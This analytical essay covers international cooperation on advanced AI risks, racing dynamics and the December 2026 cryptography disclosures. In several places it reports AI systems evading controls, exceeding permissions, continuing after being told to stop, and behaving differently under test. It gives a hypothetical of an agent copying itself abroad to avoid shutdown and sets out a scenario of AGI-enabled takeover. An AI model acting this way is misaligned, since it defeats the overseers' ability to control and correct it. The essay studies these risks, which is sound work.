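# International Cooperation on Advanced AI Risks: Whether Politics Can Keep AI Safe if the Technology Progresses Safely

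## Advanced AI risks, technical safety and the role of governments

International cooperation on advanced AI risks is the effort of governments to keep powerful artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm that no country could prevent alone. Governments began cooperating regularly in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety. Researchers and engineers look for ways to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, and governments decide whether to require those methods and how to respond to countries that do not use them. A method may remain in the laboratory for years before any law requires it.

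The systems at issue are general-purpose models, which can write text, program computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of ability at a given time. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all tasks, and several companies say they aim to build it.

Few organisations can build a frontier model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all American, make the strongest models available to the public in late 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the leading developers in China. They release many of their models with open weights, meaning they publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned at the first summit, estimates that developing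 a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At that price, most governments have no frontier developer under their own law, so they can affect how others build these systems only through trade, persuasion or agreement.

### The main risks

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. For example, an AI agent managing a company's servers might copy itself to machines abroad because a shutdown would leave its task unfinished. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to cause loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. Later incidents have made the worry more concrete. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference produced with Chinese and foreign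 experts, includes a 2026 case in which an OpenAI model got around the controls on it and affected real infrastructure. It also includes cases at Anthropic in which badly configured test environments let models reach outside systems. The Anthropic cases resulted more from human error, so they are weaker evidence about what models will do against their makers' wishes.

In misuse, the system works and a person uses it to cause harm. A criminal group might have an AI agent search a hospital's software for flaws and then write the code that locks the patient records. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same skill to fix flaws, and it remains uncertain whether they or attackers will gain more. Someone with little training might also ask a model how to grow a dangerous pathogen and receive laboratory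 advice that once required an expert colleague. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give a novice this kind of help. Nobody has a good measure of how much the difficulty of getting materials still hinders such a person.

AI could lead to conflict between states even if every system obeyed its operators. If a government believed that a rival would soon have AI able to disable its nuclear forces, it might bomb the rival's data centres before that happened. This fear rests on a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, the first state or company to build sufficiently advanced AI would use it to do AI research, increase its lead over everyone else, and then develop weapons that no rival could withstand.

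Concentration of power means a small group gains control that nobody else can check. Today, a ruler who wants to watch a whole population needs thousands of officers, some of whom may refuse. With AI that reads every message and flags every critic, the ruler would no longer depend on those officers.

Experts disagree about which of these dangers matters most, and Amadori and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to whether anyone will be able to control a superintelligence. People who hold the dominance doctrine and people who expect human extinction or permanent disempowerment disagree on this question, but they largely agree on how fast and how far AI will advance. A third group, which holds what the paper calls the replacement doctrine, expects AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor the means to prevail over all the others. This group considers the concentration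 of wealth and power a serious danger but does not worry much about one actor gaining a decisive military lead.

### What technical safety work does

Technical AI safety is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems behave as intended and resist misuse. This is difficult partly because modern AI models learn from examples, whereas programmers write ordinary software as instructions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of a very large number of connections between simple processing units to improve the model's outputs. Researchers cannot yet fully determine what a model has learned by examining it after training.

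Developers intervene at several stages because every safeguard has gaps. Their aim is alignment, which means that an AI system pursues the goals its developers or operators intend. During training, they can leave dangerous material out of the data and reward the behaviour they want, but rewards can also encourage unwanted behaviour. For example, a chatbot rewarded for earning users' approval may learn to flatter them. Before release, testers check whether the model can do dangerous things, such as plan a cyberattack, and deliberately attack its safeguards, which engineers call red teaming. Once the model is in use, filters and monitors screen for harmful requests and actions, and operators keep some means of interrupting the system or shutting it down.

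Even very good technical safety work leaves many problems unsolved. An aligned system does what the person or group directing it intends, but alignment does not settle who should direct it. An army or a would-be dictator could also use an aligned model for their own ends. Misuse is partly a technical problem, but developers cannot prevent much of the misuse of open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model.

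Someone also has to apply these methods. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Most such measures were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some into law. But developers have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves, and the pace of development pushes them to put speed before risk management. Somebody with authority over every developer has to decide which tests come before a release, who sees the results and who can stop the release. A government can do this within its own country, but no equivalent authority exists across countries, and only agreement between governments can substitute for one.

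### The central supposition

To see what politics would still have to do if the technical work went well, suppose that AI capabilities keep rising and safety methods keep pace. At each level of capability that developers reach, a developer who applies the available methods can get an aligned system that resists misuse. This assumption leaves open whether developers do apply the methods, how much money or time the methods require, and what purposes the developers and their governments have. It removes the main premise of those who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. It doesn't undermine the dominance doctrine, which already assumes that the operators stay in control.

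The supposition that AI technology progresses fits 2026 fairly well. Early in the year, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By the autumn, the World Internet Conference was charting estimates from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, with a caution that figures above 16 hours are highly uncertain. The two measures differ because METR's estimates require success only half the time, but the length of tasks that agents can complete is clearly increasing.

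Safety methods have also improved, but they have not kept up. Harmful output is now harder to get from leading models, though users can still sometimes get it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it used to be. The World Internet Conference's researchers cite tests in which some models exceeded their permissions or carried on when people told them to stop. They add that humanity "lacks rigorous scientific guarantees" that a superintelligence would remain controllable. Alignment and monitoring in late 2026 are useful but imperfect, so the second half of the supposition remains a hope about future research.

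### Political readiness

Political readiness is the will, the institutions and the agreements a government needs to require safety and keep requiring it when that means making sacrifices. Will is the least visible of these. A government shows it by keeping a safety rule that slows a profitable industry or narrows a lead over a rival. It often has to do so before the risks are well understood, and so faces what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Institutions are the bodies that put decisions into practice, such as an agency with staff who can test a frontier model and the legal power to demand access to it. Agreements with other governments are meant to keep a danger that one country has dealt with at home from reaching it from abroad, and to keep caution from giving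 other countries an advantage.

Public concern about AI and government action do not always go together. Citizens can worry for years while their government does nothing, and a government can act on the advice of its security services when few voters are paying attention. Concern may strengthen a government's will to act, but the government still needs inspectors and rivals willing to negotiate.

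Written policy is easier to mistake for readiness because it comes from governments. A law may require companies to report serious incidents even though no office has enough staff to read the reports. The best broad evidence on this gap comes from the World Internet Conference, whose researchers assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws, policies and ethical rules. Fewer than 40% had such arrangements for red teaming and safety audits, fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth had them for controlling how developers deploy risky systems.

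So governments' rules are more developed than their capacity to test and check, at least judging by what they make public. The assessment would give a low score to a country with a capable but secret testing programme. It also excludes military uses, which removes most of what bears on conflict between states. Willingness to govern is combined with resources and organisational structure in a single indicator, so the results show very little about willingness, though they show a fair amount about institutions.

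### Four degrees of cooperation

When governments say they are cooperating on AI, they may mean anything from a shared declaration to a treaty with inspections. Cooperation can be separated into four degrees, each requiring more of a state than the one before.

| Degree | What governments do | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talking | Meet, name shared risks, issue declarations | Very little, since nobody takes on a duty |
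| 2. Sharing information | Pass on test results, safety methods and warnings of incidents | Some secrecy about their own systems and weaknesses |
| 3. Common standards | Adopt the same tests, definitions and thresholds, and enforce them at home | The freedom to set easier rules than their neighbours |
| 4. Binding limits with checks | Accept ceilings or bans, and let others confirm that they comply | The right to go past the limit, and some privacy at the sites that others check |

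The checks in the fourth degree, which diplomats call verification, let each party to an agreement see whether the others are keeping it. A government can have different degrees of cooperation with different partners. Members of the European Union share a binding AI law, but they have little more than declarations with many states outside the Union.

Most activity so far belongs to the first degree, and the AI summits are its best-known form. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The next will take place in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

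The summits have drawn in rivals. The United States and China were both among the 28 countries that, with the European Union, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, 2023). However, the summit declarations impose no duties. The New Delhi declaration consists of voluntary principles, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. In July 2026, the United Nations opened another channel for cooperation in Geneva with its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

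A smaller group of countries has begun to share information. Their government testing bodies run the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and have tested AI agents together. In February 2026, the network took a small step towards common standards by publishing points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations, though these do not oblige any government to require the tests. Countries outside such groups share little information. The World Internet Conference found that warning other countries of risks and rehearsing joint responses were among the areas where governments lagged most.

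The United States and China have no treaty limiting frontier models, although the two governments held talks on AI in 2026. Companies in those two countries build most of the leading models, so a treaty that either country did not join would leave many of them outside its limits.

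## The argument that safe AI systems are not enough

The argument that politics would still matter if safety methods kept pace with capabilities has four premises:

1. A safety method protects people only where developers use it, and one careless developer may be enough for a disaster.
2. Using the method costs time, money or advantage.
3. No authority above states can compel its use.
4. An AI system that obeys its operators also serves operators who want to harm or dominate others.

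Therefore technical success needs political readiness if it is to keep people safe.

Premises 1 to 3 depend on each other and describe one route to disaster, in which somebody doesn't use the safety method. If the method had no downside for developers, they would have little reason to skip it, and if a world authority could compel them to use it, their reasons would not matter. Premise 4 describes a separate route, in which everybody uses the method but an operator orders an AI system to do something terrible. Someone who expects safety methods to spread without government help would still have to explain what would stop that operator.

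### One careless developer

Even one company that doesn't adopt a safety method can account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose ten companies build frontier models and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6% a year. Now suppose a safety method cuts a company's risk to 0.1%. If all ten companies use it, the total falls to about 1%. If only nine use it, the total is about 1.9%, and the tenth company accounts for more than half of that. These numbers are illustrative, but in general, the more effective the method is, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from companies that don't use it.

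How much one developer matters also depends on the kind of harm. Bad tax advice from a model hurts the model's users, but a pathogen someone grows with a model's help, or an agent that copies itself from server to server, can reach people who have never heard of the developer. Large, well-known companies also make mistakes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

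Perhaps careful developers could protect everyone else from careless ones. If the careful developers have the strongest models, defenders should usually find software flaws before attackers do. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made part of this case in an open letter in August 2026, writing that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. But they also warned of a "limited window" of months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell AI or security services, so they had a commercial reason to urge others to act quickly.

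Defences take time to put in place, even after a flaw is found. An AI agent might find one in a hospital's software in an afternoon, but the hospital needs months to install the fix without interrupting care. Defence is harder still in biology, because a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing before it protects anybody. Good defences can limit the damage from one careless developer, though more so in computing than in medicine. They also cost money, which a small hospital or a poor country may not have. Even a strategy that relies on defence therefore leaves a lot of work to governments.

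### What customers will pay for

Safety work has commercial drawbacks at every stage. Testing takes time before a model's release, monitoring uses computing power that could serve customers, and withholding a dangerous skill disappoints people who wanted it for good reasons. But alignment also makes products more valuable. A company will not let an agent manage its accounts if the agent ignores instructions or deletes files, so developers can charge more for more dependable agents. If all safety work were profitable in this way, governments could leave it to the market.

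Customers reward the parts of safety that they can see and that affect them. A bank choosing a coding agent will check whether the code works. It has no reason to pay extra for a model that also refuses to help a stranger grow a pathogen, because the bank would bear very little of the harm. Economists call harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. The bank also can't easily tell how the agent would behave in a situation that comes up once in ten million tasks.

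Competition makes these costs harder to bear. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that countries trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could start a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. They define AGI as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The pressure to race would depend on what states believe about each other, but even a mild rivalry means there is more to lose from a month's delay. The market will probably supply much of the alignment that makes products reliable, but much less of the safety that protects third parties.

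### Whether two national laws could be enough

A government can fine a company, seize its computers or jail its managers, but nobody can do the same to the government of a great power. The United States and China can each veto any United Nations Security Council resolution that would compel them.

A world authority may be unnecessary, however, if very few countries have frontier developers to regulate. Laws in the United States and China alone could cover most of these developers, and the two governments could pass them without an international agreement. This is a good objection because it means that a problem that seems to involve nearly 200 states mainly involves two.

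There is also some evidence that a government can restrain its own companies when it wants to. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and VandeHei likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Secret restraint has little effect abroad, though, because Chinese officials who cannot see that Washington is holding a model back have no reason to hold back one of their own.

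Two laws would also cover less of the problem over time. As chips and methods improve, companies in more countries will be able to train models that only the richest companies can train today. Open-weight models already let people run and alter systems they could never afford to train. Each government may also want the strongest models for its own army and spies, whom it can exempt from its law. National laws could still control most of the risk for some years, provided that both governments pass and enforce them while unsure what the other is doing. The governments would still need the will and the institutions that make up political readiness, but they would have less need for formal agreements.

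### Obedience, misalignment and misuse

If every developer applied the best safety methods, their systems would do what the operators wanted, which might alarm other countries. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. The models' abilities were enough to cause concern. Better alignment would give Chen little comfort, since American operators could then rely on the models more.

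Governments may also disagree about what counts as misuse. Chen's first warning was about threats to China's "political security", including people who use AI to fabricate political rumours and stir up confrontation. Many other governments would protect some of the speech that Chen has in mind, so governments could all promise to prevent misuse and mean different things by it.

The philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung have argued that there is a trade-off between misalignment and misuse, in which efforts to reduce the first risk can increase the second. For example, a general who wants to use AI-controlled drones against protesters has a reason to hesitate if the drones are unreliable and might fire on the general's own troops. Engineers remove that reason if they make the drones obey every order. They could instead build drones that refuse orders they judge to be wrong.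 These drones would refuse to fire on the protesters, but if their judgement were faulty, they might also refuse an order to stop. As a system obeys less and follows its own judgement more, safety depends less on who operates it and more on whether its makers got that judgement right.

The trade-off has exceptions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that some alignment methods could avoid increasing the risk of misuse, though they think many current ones do increase it. A developer can train a model to refuse a short list of requests, such as help with biological weapons, and still leave it easy to correct and shut down. Rules about who may use a model reduce misuse without making the model more independent. But these safeguards restrain ordinary customers much better than they restrain the developer, or a government that can order the developer to remove the safeguards.

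It is less clear that an obedient AI could help one state dominate the rest. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an attacker with superintelligence. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. These are good reasons to doubt that one country could gain permanent control. They are less reassuring about war, because a government that wrongly fears a first strike may still be quick to attack in a crisis.

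Aligned AI might also make agreements between states easier. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could supply information, help monitor arms control agreements and reduce the misunderstandings that lead to conflict. It might also let governments make binding commitments. For example, an AI inspector could search a data centre's records and report only whether anyone had broken an agreed limit, so the host would not have to reveal its secrets to foreign officials.

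Each side would want to know who had built the inspector, though, and whether the other side could deceive it. Rendall and colleagues note that adversaries can manipulate frontier systems, and that a state could also use binding commitments to coerce others by making its threats more believable. Governments would still have to let the inspector in. AI may make cooperation easier, which is a reason for optimism, but it cannot help governments that do not want to cooperate. The systems best suited to the task may also arrive at about the same time as the dangers.

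### Seth Herd's scenario

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd argues that obedient AI could still end very badly. Herd expects the first aligned AGIs to follow instructions, partly because those in charge of AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the combined values of humanity. He thinks such a system is also probably easier to build than one that pursues good values by itself, and easier to correct when something goes wrong.

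The first group to have such a system could try to stop everyone else from building one, which Herd calls a pivotal act. If AI improves fairly gradually, this will be difficult. The group's AGI would have to break into rivals' computers, sabotage their projects and then watch the whole world for new ones. The attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the group's leaders may not dare to try. If nobody tries, AGI spreads, and before long many groups have systems capable of recursive self-improvement, in which each version builds a better one.

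From then on, a single order to an AGI could be enough to take over. The AGI would hide, build robotic factories (underground, or far from Earth if necessary), use them to become more intelligent and develop new weapons, and then attack. Everyone knows that the others could give the same order, and whoever gives it first probably wins. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once, so there is no later round in which to punish an attacker. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody attacked. More players make an attack more likely, because it takes only one vicious player.

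Herd considers several solutions. AGIs could strengthen the world's computer networks, but an attacker that hides and builds its own factories could get around those defences. Countries with nuclear weapons have avoided destroying each other so far, but there are only nine of them. A small group of AGI owners with similar values could agree to jointly stop further projects, and Herd places some hope in this. A coalition could also have its AGIs watch everybody, perhaps with encryption that protects privacy, though Herd does not know whether that is possible.

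Discussion with readers led Herd to expect that the first groups with AGI will attempt a pivotal act even if it is risky, because the alternative is so obviously dangerous. Herd found none of the readers' suggested solutions workable. Herd thinks a handful of superintelligences under different governments might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely unless they find ways to cooperate that nobody has yet thought of. Herd hopes that the first people to discuss world politics with a superhuman AGI will declare a global moratorium, share the benefits widely and use as little force as possible.

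The scenario depends on attackers having an advantage and preparing unnoticed. Eli Tyre, whose similar argument Herd cites, says a pivotal act is necessary if the decisive weapons favour the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if a group can develop them cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds these conditions plausible because attackers will choose whichever weapons meet them. But secret factories would need chips, energy and materials, and other governments would be using their own AGIs to look for them. Herd calls the outcome "frighteningly likely" without giving a probability, and acknowledges good arguments that it is not inevitable.

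Herd's essay is useful because it assumes technical success and still finds no safe outcome without a political decision. The decision Herd hopes for has its own danger. A group that used an obedient AGI to enforce a worldwide ban would have power that nobody else could check, so nobody could make it keep its promise to share the benefits.

### Stephen Casper and the alignment researchers

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, doubts there will be the short, decisive period that Herd expects, and argues that keeping AI safe is a permanent task for institutions. He reasons that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will control the technology or it will spread. He thinks it will spread, as powerful technologies have before. Nuclear weapons might have allowed one country to control the world in the 1940s, but no country did.

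Alignment would then be enough for safety only if no catastrophe could come from the combined effects of many systems that each work as intended, and if everyone in control of powerful AI were reliably responsible and well-meaning. Casper considers both conditions very uncertain and again compares AI to nuclear technology. Engineers have more or less solved the technical problem of nuclear technology, since reactors produce electricity and bombs destroy cities when their owners want them to. But people still live with the danger of nuclear war because of how states behave.

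Casper also believes that alignment work can make matters worse by speeding up AI development and making misuse more harmful. Casper thinks companies benefit when people see the danger as a technical problem, because solving it would bring those companies great wealth and power. Casper wants the AI safety community to prioritize transparency, accountability, disaster preparation, and governments' ability to regulate.

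An alignment researcher replied that hardly anyone in the field thinks technical work is sufficient. Researchers talk about governance and competitive pressure all the time, and some organisations have moved from technical work to policy. The researcher noted that some laboratories study dangerous viruses with inadequate precautions, but that this does not make inventing high-containment laboratories a waste of time. The researcher argued that one group should make the precautions better and cheaper while another gets laboratories to use them. Casper answered that much of the community behaves as if alignment were the main problem, whatever its members say, and that the essay was addressing frontier companies and their allies in particular.

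The critic is right that a method can be necessary without being sufficient. A law that requires good safety practice achieves little if nobody knows what good practice is. Casper thinks current alignment methods are more likely than not good enough already, whereas the critic expects future systems to be much harder to align. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in support the critic's view. If safety methods do keep pace with capabilities, this disagreement disappears, but Casper's point about the people in control still applies.

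It is harder to settle whether the task is permanent. Another reader of Casper's essay argued that the task would last a few decades at most, because systems much more capable than people would transform institutions and solve most coordination problems. That could happen if the people who control the systems want it to. But a ruler who benefits from weak institutions could ask an aligned system to keep them weak, and the system would comply. Casper's view also has a difficulty, since it requires public support to last through long periods in which nothing goes wrong.

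### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

A recent case shows how a model can do exactly what its makers ask and still leave governments with a difficult decision. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep bank transfers and private messages secret. Much of it relies on problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, so anyone who finds a shortcut may be able to read what others believe is secret.

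Companies had been using AI to look for such shortcuts and had published some of the results. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so publishing them posed little danger.

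The next discoveries were more serious. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of findings that affect some of the cryptography now in use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had promptly reported the flaws to the US government. They restricted access to the findings, decided not to publish their methods and began adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

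By all accounts, the models worked as intended. The researchers wanted to know what the models could do before releasing them, and to give defenders time to act. But a description of a weakness is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so somebody had to decide which governments would receive it.

The companies named only the US government in their statement. That is understandable for American companies, but one of the agencies involved was the NSA, whose job includes reading other countries' communications. If only the NSA knew the details, it might have an advantage over every country that had not yet changed its encryption. European experts worried about depending on American intelligence in this way, according to UNN's *Європу непокоїть можливий контроль США над шифруванням через ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Politico report. Telling more governments would help them protect themselves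 sooner, but it would also let them spy on each other, on companies and on private citizens until everyone had changed their encryption.

Reports differ on what the NSA then asked for. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. Reuters' sources, cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused, and that the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances and give it the first look at significant findings. VandeHei agrees that the administration requested a pause but found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention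 a pause in their statement. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing these accounts. The accounts of the request therefore depend on unnamed sources, although several news organisations reported it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure and closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, but opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography is strong because experts have spent decades trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption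 products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument does not depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her essay in their statement to make the same point about adversaries.

A pause by American companies would have drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the lead in cryptography is the same as the lead in AI generally, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of it. The NSA can put pressure on American companies but has no authority over Chinese ones. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the American companies' work.

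Goldwasser's argument is stronger against a long pause than against a short one. A pause of a few months may be valuable if defenders use it well. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had originally intended, and a hospital or a small government will probably need longer. The pause would help all of them more if Chinese laboratories paused too, but none of the reports mentions an attempt to arrange that.

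Other governments can begin replacing their encryption without learning how the attacks work, because the post-quantum standards are public, but they need to know what to replace first. The security expert Christopher Soghoian complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the American standards agency has not named the affected algorithms and that the experts who know the details appear to be sworn to secrecy. Outsiders have had to guess from hints in the NSA's guidance, and a rushed change can take important systems offline. Naming the algorithms would help foreign governments set priorities, but it would also show hostile code-breakers where to look.

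## Why rival states may race although both want safety

Two governments that want safe AI and know how to build it may still speed up development or cut safety work, because each fears that the other will get ahead. Company leaders have described the same problem in their industry. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Governments face the same difficulty, and they have to consider military power as well as profits.

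### The security dilemma and two games

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. The problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones, a point that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, take from the political scientist Robert Jervis. AI fits this description because an agent that finds flaws in a country's own power grid can also find them in a rival's. The Chinese security chief's alarm about American models in September 2026 shows how threatening one state's AI can look to another.

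In game theory, an outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the one in Seth Herd's scenario, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so mutual racing is the only stable outcome. An assurance game has two stable outcomes. Its other name, the stag hunt, comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other will too, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares catches nothing.

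The two games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow down is worth little unless breaking it is punished. In an assurance game, each side wants to keep the promise as long as it believes the other is keeping it, so both mainly need evidence of each other's compliance. People who say that nobody can stop an AI race usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, but Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would bring decisive military power, a race to build it would also risk war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, which gives both sides a reason to cooperate.

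### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

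If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', a team that cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth se. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting when the two effects balance, at a precaution level of s = µ/(en), or takes full precautions if µ/(en) is 1 or more.

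If µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is 2 and enmity is full, two teams would both be completely safe. Five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five would reduce that chance to 20%. More rivals and more hostility therefore both increase the danger. A higher µ reduces it, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety.

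More surprisingly, information about capability can increase the risk. For two teams with the same µ and full enmity, the formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, a risk of one third if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if every team's capability is public. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a leader with a close rival takes very little.

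However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

In this model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker state win sometimes and reach a different conclusion about information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead nearly decides the race, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. One of their examples is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. American officials did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later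 wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

### How safety research can start a race

In the models so far, teams or states choose how careful to be. The next example uses invented numbers to illustrate what could happen when researchers make racing safer.

Two states each choose whether to go slow or race. If both go slow, there is no disaster and each gets 0.5. If one races and no disaster follows, the racer gets 1 and the other state gets 0. If both race and no disaster follows, each gets 0.5 on average. In a disaster, each state loses L = 4 and gains nothing. The probability of disaster is p if one state races and q if both do.

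At first, p is 0.20 and q is 0.25. A lone racer has an 80% chance of gaining 1 and a 20% chance of losing 4, so its expected gain is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Researchers then make racing four times safer, cutting p to 0.05 and q to 0.0625.

| A state's choice | Its rival's choice | Expected payoff before the research | Expected payoff after the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Race | Slow | 0 | 0.75 |
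| Slow | Race | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Race | Race | −0.625 | 0.22 |

Before the research, the states are in an assurance game, in which each does best by matching its rival. If both are going slow, a state that switches to racing gets 0 instead of 0.5. If both are racing, a state would do even worse by slowing alone. A state does better to go slow if it thinks its rival is at least 26% likely to do the same.

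The safety research makes the race less deadly but harder to stop, because racing is now each state's best choice whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race, and each expects a payoff of about 0.22. If they were already racing, this is a large improvement on −0.625. If both were going slow, each loses more than half of its expected payoff, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 6%.

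The switch happens when a lone racer's expected payoff, (1 − p) − pL, exceeds 0.5. This requires p to be below 0.5/(1 + L), which is 10% when L is 4. If the loss from disaster, L, were 49, the threshold would be 1%, so governments that dread disaster more would be tempted to race only once safety methods were much better.

The outcome is worst just below the threshold. With p slightly under 10% and q still a quarter higher, two racers each expect a payoff of about −0.06. As p falls further, their payoff rises back towards 0.5. Safety research that starts a race can therefore do a lot of harm if it is only moderately good, but does little if it is very good. If p is above about 31%, slowing is best even against a rival who races.

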